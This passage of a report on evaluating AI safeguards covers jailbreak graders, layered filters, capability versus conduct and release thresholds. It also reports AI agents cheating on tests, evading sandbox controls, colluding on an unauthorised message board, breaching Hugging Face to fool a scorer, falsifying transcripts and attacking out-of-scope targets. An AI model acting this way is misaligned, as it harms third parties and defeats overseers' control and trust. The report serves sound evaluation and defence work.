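Grading replies to harmful requests is harder, because a reply that doesn't refuse may still be worthless. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a benchmark of 313 forbidden questions and a grader that deals with willingness and usefulness separately. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal ($r = 1$) or not ($r = 0$), then rates how specific ($s$) and how convincing ($c$) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

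$$(1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a compliant reply that is neither specific nor convincing. A reply that complies but rates only $s = 2$ and $c = 3$ scores 0.375. A grader that counts every non-refusal as a success would give it full marks.

A grader that records whether the model was willing to help measures conduct, but people read its result as the amount of help an attacker got, which also depends on ability. The combined StrongREJECT score shares AgentHarm's weakness, since incompetence lowers it just as refusals do, so the company should again count refusals, useless attempts and useful answers separately. If the agent agrees to write an exploit and the code doesn't run, the attacker gains nothing, but the next, more capable version may agree just as often and write code that works.

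Souly and colleagues compared their grader, StrongREJECT, with seven others on 1,361 replies that people had rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overestimated the harm by 0.48 on average, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. Phrase matching's ranking of the attacks had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT and 0.82 for HarmBench's classifier. The replies came from models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so these figures are dated.

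They found one reason for the inflated scores by running the attacks on a model without safety training. The attacks that best overcame refusals in other models tended to make this model's answers worse, which suggests that jailbreaks damage ability. However, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found jailbreaks that leave a system's answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. These were universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of malicious requests to the same system. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the institute found one in every system it had tested.

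The choice of grader can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models and graded the replies in several ways. The average success rate was 68.3% with phrase matching and 26.8% when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. For one attack, the rates were 96.0% and 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the replies to that attack and found that 31 only restated the request. However, they had no independent human labels for checking the graders, and small models may produce more useless replies than large ones.

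Nguyen and colleagues also sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests 100 times each, without any jailbreak. In the main experiment, one try per request had produced no successes. With 100 tries, half the requests received at least one reply that met the StrongREJECT criteria. The researchers' own informal reading put the figure at 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard will hold, but repetition also gives the grader more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 100 is

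$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

As in the alignment battery, a person should read the replies that decide the result.

### Testing the layers

The company should test each layer alone to find out what it contributes, then test the complete system.

| Layer | Test it alone by | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Account rules | Having testers without a genuine need apply for restricted access | Share of them admitted; share of genuine applicants turned away |
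| Request filter | Sending it harmful and legitimate requests, with no model behind it | Share of each that it blocks |
| Model's refusals | Running the same requests with the filters off | Refusals, useless attempts and useful answers |
| Answer filter | Giving it stored answers, including harmful ones from a helpful-only model | Share of harmful and harmless answers that it blocks |
| Monitoring | Letting testers misuse accounts for several days | Time to suspension; help obtained by then; honest accounts suspended |

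Here the team turns the filters off but keeps the model's normal training, because they want to know how often the model refuses. In the capability battery, the team turns refusals off for a different purpose.

Multiplying the failure rates of separate layers gives the failure rate of the whole system only if the layers fail independently. Suppose the request filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model alone complies with 20%. If the two fail independently, 2% of harmful requests get past both. If the model complies with every request the filter misses, 10% do. Attackers look for requests that get past both, so it is safer to assume 10% until a test of the whole system shows otherwise.

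That test has to cover the version the company releases. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final system because of a configuration problem in the deployed version. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the safeguards before the update. The coding company should schedule time to test again after the last fix.

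### Stating how much protection there is

"The system stopped 98% of attacks" could describe 200 careless attempts or a month of expert work. The company should report who the attackers were, what they knew about the system and how long they had. It should also show how the share of harmful requests that got useful help rose as attackers spent more time or made more attempts. The $3/n$ bound for $n$ runs without a failure doesn't apply, because attackers learn from each failed attempt and so their attempts aren't independent.

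AISI measures effort by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. For biological misuse, that time rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours between two leading models released six months apart. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. This measure covers only the first discovery, because once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it with little effort until the developer fixes it. If the model's weights are public, the developer can't fix it, and users can remove the filters.

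Protection also varies by subject. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. AISI also found systems that answered some malicious requests in a protected category without any jailbreak. An average over categories would hide these differences, so the company should give a figure for each category and list those it didn't test. It also can't assume that a more capable model will resist attacks better. In data from a public attack competition, AISI found that a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

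FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) measures effort by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a factor of 100. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break.

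That result for GPT-5.6 Sol appears to conflict with OpenAI's own system card from the same month, but they can both be true because the testers had different access and may have faced different versions of the safeguards. According to the security vendor Penligent, the card states that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. AISI's testers had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning they had some inside knowledge or access that ordinary users lack. As in a capability test, testers who fail to find a jailbreak have not shown that none exists.

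A usable summary for the coding agent, with invented figures, might read: "Two experts who knew how the filters worked each spent 40 hours trying to get the system to help with network intrusion. They found no universal jailbreak, but they got useful help with 3% of the individual requests. We did not test whether the system would help with phishing. It refused 2% of legitimate security jobs."

### Why good safeguards don't replace alignment tests

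A company with strong filters might question paying for alignment tests as well, since the agent's tendencies may seem irrelevant if the filters stop it from helping with a cyberattack.

Misuse filters screen for harmful requests and answers. They don't help when a customer asks the agent to repair a service and the agent logs in to a neighbouring machine with a password it found, because the request is innocent and the login looks like routine administration. The account rules don't help either, because the customer is honest. Bengio and colleagues likewise treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk.

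In simulations, agents have taken harmful steps that nobody requested. AISI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a target through software it relies on. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were off, so the test doesn't show how many attacks they would have stopped.

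The objection is stronger if "safeguards" includes a monitor that compares each of the agent's actions with the job it was given. It could catch the borrowed password, and a company that lets an agent work unsupervised should probably have one. But the company can't tell whether the monitor is good enough without knowing how often the agent oversteps. Over a million jobs, a monitor that catches 90% of violations would miss 1,000 if the agent oversteps in 1% of jobs, but only ten if it oversteps in 0.01%.

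## Reading runs in which skill and conduct are mixed

If the coding agent breaks into a server that its instructions put off limits, the company learns both that the agent tried and that it was good enough to succeed. A count of break-ins mixes the two. The chance of a harmful result in a run is

$$P(\text{harm}) = a \times q,$$

where $a$ is the chance that the agent attempts the harmful act and $q$ the chance that an attempt succeeds.

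Suppose model X attempts a harmful action in 60% of runs and succeeds in 10% of those, while model Y attempts it in 10% of runs and succeeds in 60% of those. Both cause harm in 6% of runs. If an upgrade then raises both success rates to 90%, X causes harm in 54% of runs and Y in 9%. A company that had recorded only the 6% harm rate would have had no warning of this difference.

Success rates can rise quickly between models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that AISI built with strong defences and no planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to take control of it in every run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The network had no human defenders, and a setup error let the models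 start further inside it than AISI intended, so the result doesn't carry over directly to real companies.

The 54% forecast for model X also assumes that $a$ stays the same. A more skilled agent might overstep more often because more of its ideas look workable, or less often because it can finish more jobs legitimately. The company therefore has to measure both factors again for each version.

A well-behaved agent makes too few attempts for the company to estimate $q$ from its misconduct. In 200 runs, Y would make about 20 attempts and succeed in 12, which gives a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The capability battery, where the team tells the agent to make the attempt, is a better source for $q$. Unless the agent is sandbagging, its success rate there will probably be at least as high as when it acts on its own initiative.

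### Similar skill, different conduct

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to an experiment on this distinction. The researchers gave eight models the role of a criminal in a text-based simulation and ran each model three times on 40 tasks, such as theft and kidnapping. They measured how well each model carried out each step, as judged by other models, and how often it used more force or destruction than the task required, which they call over-harm. They didn't measure whether a model would choose to commit a crime, because they assigned the crimes.

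| Measure | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that did not fail | 85.2% | 84.2% |
| Runs with over-harm | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Runs that completed the crime | 62.2% | 14.2% |

The two models appear equally skilled at individual steps, but Haiku went further than it needed to in more than three times as many runs as the other model. Tang and colleagues conclude that capability and propensity need to be measured separately. However, Haiku also finished more than four times as many crimes, so the two models are similar in skill only if skill means carrying out single steps.

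Across all eight models, the rank correlation between step-by-step skill and over-harm was −0.02. If skill is measured by completed crimes instead, the published rates give about +0.33. With eight models, the standard deviation expected by chance is 0.38, so neither figure can show whether skill and over-harm are related. The difference in over-harm between the two Claude models is better supported, since it was statistically significant and both models faced the same tasks. Over-harm describes how far a model goes after someone has told it to commit a crime, so it is not quite the $a$ in the formula, which describes whether the model starts.

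### A time horizon that depends on how cheating counts

Misconduct can also distort a capability score. The clearest example is METR's (2026) measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June. METR, a non-profit evaluator, summarises a model's skill at software work as a 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes on half of its attempts (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

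To find the horizon, METR gives a model more than 100 tasks that take people from a few minutes to about a day. It then fits a curve to the results,

$$P(t) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $P(t)$ is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time $t$, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ is the steepness and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the chance is one half.

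GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. METR had detected less cheating in every other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
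| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with the figure for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The highest value is more than twenty times as large as 11.3 hours.

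An agent's score depends on how runs with cheating are counted. Suppose that in 100 runs an agent solves 40 tasks honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if they are discarded and 60% if they count as successes.

A customer who wants to know how much work the agent will complete within the rules can use the 40%. As a measure of ability it may be too low, because the agent might have solved some of the 20 tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. The 60% is how often the agent passes the test by any means, and it equals the agent's honest ability only if the agent could have solved all 20 without cheating. The 50% is an accurate measure of honest ability only if the agent would have done as well on those 20 tasks as on the rest. That is doubtful, because agents may cheat most on tasks they can't solve, and discarding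 those runs would then leave an easier test.

METR considers none of its three values a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far longer than any task in the set. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

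The coding company could learn more by closing the loophole and rerunning the affected tasks. Until then, it should publish all three scores and say what each one measures. If the cheating took skill, as finding an unknown flaw in the test software would, the company should also record it as evidence of that skill.

AISI found that every model it tested in its own cyber evaluations had attempted to cheat. The Decoder reports that attempt rates across 475 runs per model ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs, which is close enough to GPT-5.4's rate that the difference could be chance. These rates don't measure how often the cheating worked. They may also depend on the test, since METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often a model cheats.

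### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, with fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended the agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round these controls and broke into parts of the company's research systems and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An internal research model was responsible for most of the intrusion.

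METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI's account also describes agents that refused.

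Many of these agents had been stuck. OpenAI found that the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. METR adds that some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be exploited. Capability batteries need tasks at or beyond the limit of what a model can do, so they create a strong incentive to cheat. A team that looks only at the final scores will miss what the agents do when they get stuck.

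The figures don't give a rate of misconduct. The 700 attackers were 58% of the 1,200 agents on the message board, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Those 1,200 had already broken a rule by using the board, and they influenced one another, so their runs weren't independent. METR and Redwood's inquiry was also limited, because three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

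In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on July 5 didn't know about the board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI later estimated that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach, but that system wasn't running on these evaluations.

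### Out-of-scope actions in the UK institute's tests

AISI had a smaller incident the same month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted a cyber challenge with access to the live internet. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

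Mythos 5 acted out of scope in nine of 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%). Counting actions instead of runs would exaggerate how common this behaviour was, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the actions. The runs weren't fully independent, though, since later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online.

The most serious attempts failed, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. An evaluation that counted only harm would therefore have recorded none. AISI warns that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have succeeded.

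AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Willison is not at all surprised that agents attacked real targets under those conditions. The missing controls explain why nothing stopped the agents sooner, but not why they tried. They tried partly because mistakes in some prompts led them to believe that the challenge had no solution within its scope. However, agents also overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that were in scope and named some systems that were not. AISI acknowledges that it didn't specifically tell the agents not to deceive people.

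AISI's later simulation of supply-chain attacks is harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5 completed none. Because these rates count only completed attacks, each is a product of $a$ and $q$. Astra and Sol would differ this much if both attempted attacks in 30% of runs and succeeded in 97% and 21% of those attempts, respectively. They would also differ this much if they attempted attacks in 49% and 10.5% of runs and both succeeded 60% of the time. GPT-5.5's result could mean that it never attempted an attack or that all its attempts failed.

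AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so the difference probably isn't entirely due to skill. Astra also often asked for permission, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A grader needs a rule for such cases before counting them. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope explicitly, Astra still occasionally completed an attack. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

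### Why these runs give no deployment rate

To estimate how often an agent will cause harm in use, the company has to account for its safeguards and for the jobs that customers actually give it. If $w_s$ is the share of situation $s$ in real use and $b_s$ the share of harmful attempts that the safeguards stop there, the rate is

$$H = \sum_s w_s\, a_s\, (1-b_s)\, q_s.$$

A capability run with the filters off sets $b_s$ to zero for those filters. It also gives far too much weight to difficult hacking tasks, which most customers never assign. The chance of an attempt, $a_s$, can also differ from its value in production, because the test may use another harness and system prompt. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 with the production ChatGPT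 harness and system prompt.

Dividing a safeguards-off rate by 100 would still not give a deployment rate, because OpenAI's figure applies to one kind of misconduct on one set of tasks, and another company's system prompt may have much less effect. Customers may also give an agent real passwords and far longer jobs than in the test. Different mixes of situations could explain why OpenAI found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions overall, while AISI found more unsanctioned attacks by Astra in its simulation.

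Runs with safeguards off are still useful because they reveal behaviour that the safeguards may have to stop, but the company needs the alignment battery to find out how common that behaviour is in normal use.

### Sending each finding to the right record

The coding company should read every capability transcript for conduct as well as skill. Before the runs begin, the team should write down which systems and shortcuts are off limits, or it will be arguing about what counts as cheating after seeing the results. It can then record each run twice, once for skill and once for conduct.

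| What the agent did | Capability record | Alignment record |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the task within the rules | Success | No misconduct |
| Failed within the rules | Failure | No misconduct |
| Reported that the task was impossible and stopped | Failure, or excluded if an engineer finds the task broken | No misconduct; note that it stopped safely |
| Passed by breaking the rules | Scored all three ways; rerun after closing the loophole | Attempt, successful |
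| Broke the rules and still failed | Failure, or excluded when the team discards cheating runs | Attempt, unsuccessful |
| Acted on a system outside the test | Score the task as above; note any skill the action showed | Attempt and its outcome; stop the run and investigate |

The team can grade conduct in these transcripts as it does in the alignment battery. Asking the agent whether it cheated is not enough, because AISI found that models didn't reliably admit to cheating and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The company should also store its logs where the agent can't change them. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

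Each conduct finding should go to the alignment team with enough detail to reconstruct what happened. According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigations to establish which models were involved, what the test conditions were, which safeguards were active and how the agent's reasoning developed. Investigations should also establish whether the agent deceived people or worked with other copies of itself, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

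The alignment team can then define the behaviour and measure its rate in new situations with the production configuration. It shouldn't add the capability runs to that rate, because they used a different configuration and different tasks. The alignment team should also share its findings with the capability team. If the agent breaks into a neighbouring server during an alignment test, the capability team needs to know that the agent has that ability.

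Conduct findings may drop because a model has learned to avoid detection. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. It would be more worried if a later model showed much less misconduct. The planted examples that the company uses to test its judge are only a partial check, because they may not cover every way a model has found to hide misconduct.

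## Setting thresholds and deciding what evidence each one calls for

The company now has separate records of what its coding agent can do and how it behaves. Before the next version arrives, the company has to decide which results will change its plans. It needs capability thresholds, which are the levels of ability at which its own rules require stronger safeguards, security or restraint. It also needs behaviour limits, which are the highest rates of each kind of misconduct that it will accept in a release.

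A company can release an agent that crosses a capability threshold once the protections are strong enough. Crossing the threshold isn't a failure, because the skill needed to break into a hospital's network also helps the hospital's own staff find the weakness first. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* similarly defines thresholds as levels at which abilities "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". Misconduct has no comparable benefit, so if the agent exceeds a behaviour limit, the company should delay the release or restrict it, for example by removing the agent's network access until a later version behaves better.

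Mixing up the two kinds of rule creates bad incentives. If a high score on a hacking test blocks the release, the people running the test have a reason not to try very hard to get one, and if frequent misconduct leads only to extra paperwork, nobody has to fix the agent.

### Which end of the interval to use

Suppose the agent exploits the flaw in 30 of 50 test programs. If the programs are a fair sample, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate is above 47%, and 95% confident that it is below 72%. An honest advertisement would use the 47%, but a judgement about danger should use the 72%, because the company would be relying on the agent being weak and the test may have understated its ability by chance.

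In each row of the table below, the observed rate looks acceptable and the relevant bound does not. The figures are invented.

| What the company wants to say | Bound to use | Result and requirement | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is too weak to need extra safeguards | Upper bound on ability | 1 full intrusion in 30 attempts; threshold 10% | The bound is 15%, so the company must act as if the agent had crossed |
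| The agent does what we advertise | Lower bound on ability | 30 of 50 tasks solved; advertised rate 50% | The bound is 47%, so the company can't make the claim yet |
| The agent rarely exceeds its scope | Upper bound on the misconduct rate | 2 violations in 1,000 runs; limit 0.5% | The bound is 0.63%, so the release doesn't meet the limit |

These bounds account only for chance. If the team used a poor harness or the agent underperformed on purpose, the upper bound describes how the agent performed in the test rather than what it can do, and more runs won't fix that. The company therefore needs a margin for weak elicitation on top of the statistical one.

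Developers already apply the upper-bound logic informally. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of new results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra. On 1 September it concluded, in *Path to Astra*, that the model met the threshold. A rule that required proof would have taken effect 25 days later than one triggered when the company could no longer rule the ability out. Google seems to have reached a similar point with its newest model. The blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that, according to the summary of the model's safety assessment, various thresholds could not be ruled out.

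With this cautious approach, a developer who relies on older tests can't rule anything out once models improve enough to get nearly full marks on them. Every new model then counts as dangerous, so the threshold no longer distinguishes between them, and legitimate security staff lose access to tools they could have used safely. The solution is harder tests, since switching to the lower bound would only hide the problem.

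### From a harm to a threshold

The company should start from a particular harm and the path that leads to it. Someone of ordinary skill might open an account, have the agent break into a hospital's network, spread from machine to machine and encrypt the patient records for ransom. If $p_k$ is the chance of completing stage $k$ once the earlier stages have succeeded, the chance of completing the whole attack is

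$$P = \prod_k p_k.$$

If an attacker must complete four stages with success probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the whole attack succeeds 4% of the time. If the agent raises the 0.2 to 0.8, the attack succeeds 16% of the time. Help with the hardest stage therefore matters most, and a threshold on an easier stage would miss the change. Some stages can be completed in more than one way. An attacker who can get in by phishing or by exploiting a flaw, each with a 30% chance, gets in 51% of the time if the two are independent, so an agent that is poor at phishing may still be dangerous.

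Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, turn paths like this into an estimate of expected harm. For each path $j$, they multiply the number of attempts a year $N_j$, the chance of success $P_j$ and the harm per success $h_j$. The extra harm from a model under release condition $r$ is

$$\Delta H_r = s_r \sum_j \left(N_j^{\text{AI}} P_j^{\text{AI}} h_j^{\text{AI}} - N_j^{0} P_j^{0} h_j^{0}\right),$$

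where the superscript 0 marks the world without the model. The factor $s_r$ measures exposure. It is 1 for an interface open to the public, lower for vetted customers, and possibly above 1 for published weights, since anyone can remove the safeguards.

They estimate that public access to a model with the cyber ability of Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the figure below $1 billion, a restricted release would have to cut exposure to

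$$s_r = \frac{1}{67.9} \approx 1.5\%$$

of the public level. The $1 billion comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to the damage from a single incident, so setting it against a yearly total gives only an order of magnitude.

These numbers are far too uncertain to base a release on. They scale with an estimate of global cybercrime losses, $500 billion a year, whose 90% interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Across that interval alone, the required exposure ranges from about 7% down to 0.7%. The exposure factors are the researchers' own guesses. About 73% of the total comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, where defenders will also have AI, which the model doesn't account for. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge all of this, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number. The coding company can still use the formula to see what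 it has to find out. If two colleagues disagree about a threshold, they can usually trace the disagreement to the number of attackers, their chance of success, the damage or the exposure.

Once the company has a path, it needs tests that could rule the ability out. The attack must depend on the skill being tested, and current models must still fail part of the test. Anterola and colleagues reject Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, because the best models already solve about 93% of it. They prefer a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. A model that can't complete the attack might still help a human attacker with individual steps, so the company would need other tests for that path.

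The company also needs an alert level, which it expects its models to reach before the threshold. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert threshold is meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The gap between the two levels should depend on how much a model can improve between tests. On the 32-step attack, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex averaged about 11 steps in February 2026, and GPT-5.5 averaged 22 in April and finished the attack in two of ten runs. A developer who wanted a warning one release earlier would have had to set the alert near an average of 11 steps, because no model released up to February had finished the attack and a count of finished attacks would have given no warning.

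An early alert should be a small burden, since it only obliges the team to test harder and prepare safeguards. Google DeepMind allows itself to raise the alert level if a model triggers the alert while still far from the danger level. That is reasonable when the alert was too sensitive, but the coding company should require written reasons for the change from someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

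Finally, the company should write down its response before it sees the result. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes setting criteria in advance as ordinary practice in risk management. Google DeepMind, by contrast, may choose specific protections only when a model reaches a capability level, because it can't always foresee what will work. The coding company could handle that uncertainty by setting minimum protections in advance. For example, if the upper bound passes the threshold, only vetted customers get the hacking tools, and outside testers must attack the filters before anyone else can.

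### Similar ability under different rules

Anterola and colleagues use two models from April 2026 to show that when developers set thresholds separately, models with similar abilities can be treated differently. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber ability, which brought extra safeguards and a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on the 32-step attack, but triggered nothing under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because that policy had no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 of the policy had listed cyber operations as a possible serious risk without setting a threshold for them, and version 3.0 dropped the category.

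The difference in rules is clearer than the difference in ability. The paper reports that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six of ten. The GPT-5.5 figure comes from OpenAI's system card and the Mythos figure from a later AISI evaluation. AISI's April report had Mythos completing three of ten. Even the gap between six and two could easily be due to chance with so few runs (Fisher's exact test gives $p = 0.17$), and both models averaged 22 steps. The comparison also covers only written rules. A company without a threshold can still choose to restrict a model, although outsiders can't hold it to that choice next time.

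Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that every developer add safeguards once a model can finish the 32-step attack at all. Everyone would use the same harness and allow 100 million tokens per run. To avoid relying on one lucky run, they require the lower confidence bound on the completion rate to exceed zero. But they use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is above zero whenever at least one run succeeds. One completion in ten runs gives a lower bound of 0.25%, so a single lucky run would still be enough to require safeguards.

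A danger threshold should trigger at the first success, but the rule handles zero successes poorly. The paper lists several models with no successes in ten runs as having a success rate below 5%, yet the 95% upper bound after ten failures is 26%. Getting that bound below 5% takes 59 runs without a success. At 100 million tokens per run, a small company might decide that adding the safeguards is cheaper than proving it doesn't need them.

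The proposed minimum no longer distinguishes between the leading models, because newer models have taken over AISI's better-defended network in every finished run. Anterola and colleagues add higher levels for finding unknown flaws and for attacking hardened targets, and these levels are now more useful.

### Where company frameworks use ability, conduct and safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability and sets two levels, High and Critical. It defines its cyber levels by what a model can do, such as automating attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". Google DeepMind defines its cyber level by whether a model's help with attacks would add expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's level. Google DeepMind's definition is closer to what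 people care about, but it is harder to test because someone has to estimate the harm.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework (April 2026) is the most explicit about how a model's conduct affects the decision. Its "critical" levels concern severe harm, and its "tracked" levels concern lesser but still significant harm.

| Level the model has reached | What Google DeepMind must find before external release | Does this also apply to internal use? |
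|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing further | No |
| Misuse, such as cyberattacks | Safeguards reduce the risk enough and the weights are secure | The safeguard finding does not |
| Speeding up or automating AI research | The same, taking the model's tendencies into account | Yes, if the use is high-risk |
| Stealth and situational awareness | The same, or the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would cause harm | Yes, if the use is high-risk |

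At the critical levels, the company adds a safety case. Its top row depends heavily on the capability tests, because a model that seems too weak to be dangerous is acceptable whatever its conduct or safeguards. One missed ability would let a model past every other check in the framework. In the bottom row, good conduct can replace safeguards entirely, so the alignment battery has to support a claim that dangerous tendencies are very unlikely.

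Google DeepMind also considers what rival models can do, because releasing a model adds little risk if an equally capable public model already has weak safeguards. OpenAI's framework has a similar idea of "marginal risk". The reasoning is sound for any single release, but if every developer follows it, the least careful one determines what safeguards the others need.

OpenAI's framework deals with conduct less precisely. ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, credits the 2025 version with covering misalignment when OpenAI uses models internally, but complains that it doesn't state how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. Without that requirement, it is hard to show that OpenAI has broken its own rule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework, but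 the April 2025 version still appears to be the latest published one.

OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches the public, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It also requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Because OpenAI doesn't yet trust that evidence enough, it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring at the research stage and gives the model's behaviour more weight as the model gains access to people and systems.

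Anthropic's policy, in version 3.2 from April 2026, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but doesn't name the tests that would show a model had crossed them. Anterola and colleagues quote it as calling for "a compelling argument" that the model doesn't significantly raise the likelihood of catastrophic harm. A developer could base that argument on a weak model or on strong safeguards, so the policy doesn't separate capability from safeguards. Anthropic admitted in April that, read literally, "many models already" give significant help with novel weapons. It said the literal reading didn't capture the risk it had in mind and that it would probably change the wording. This is a good reason to choose the tests while writing the threshold.

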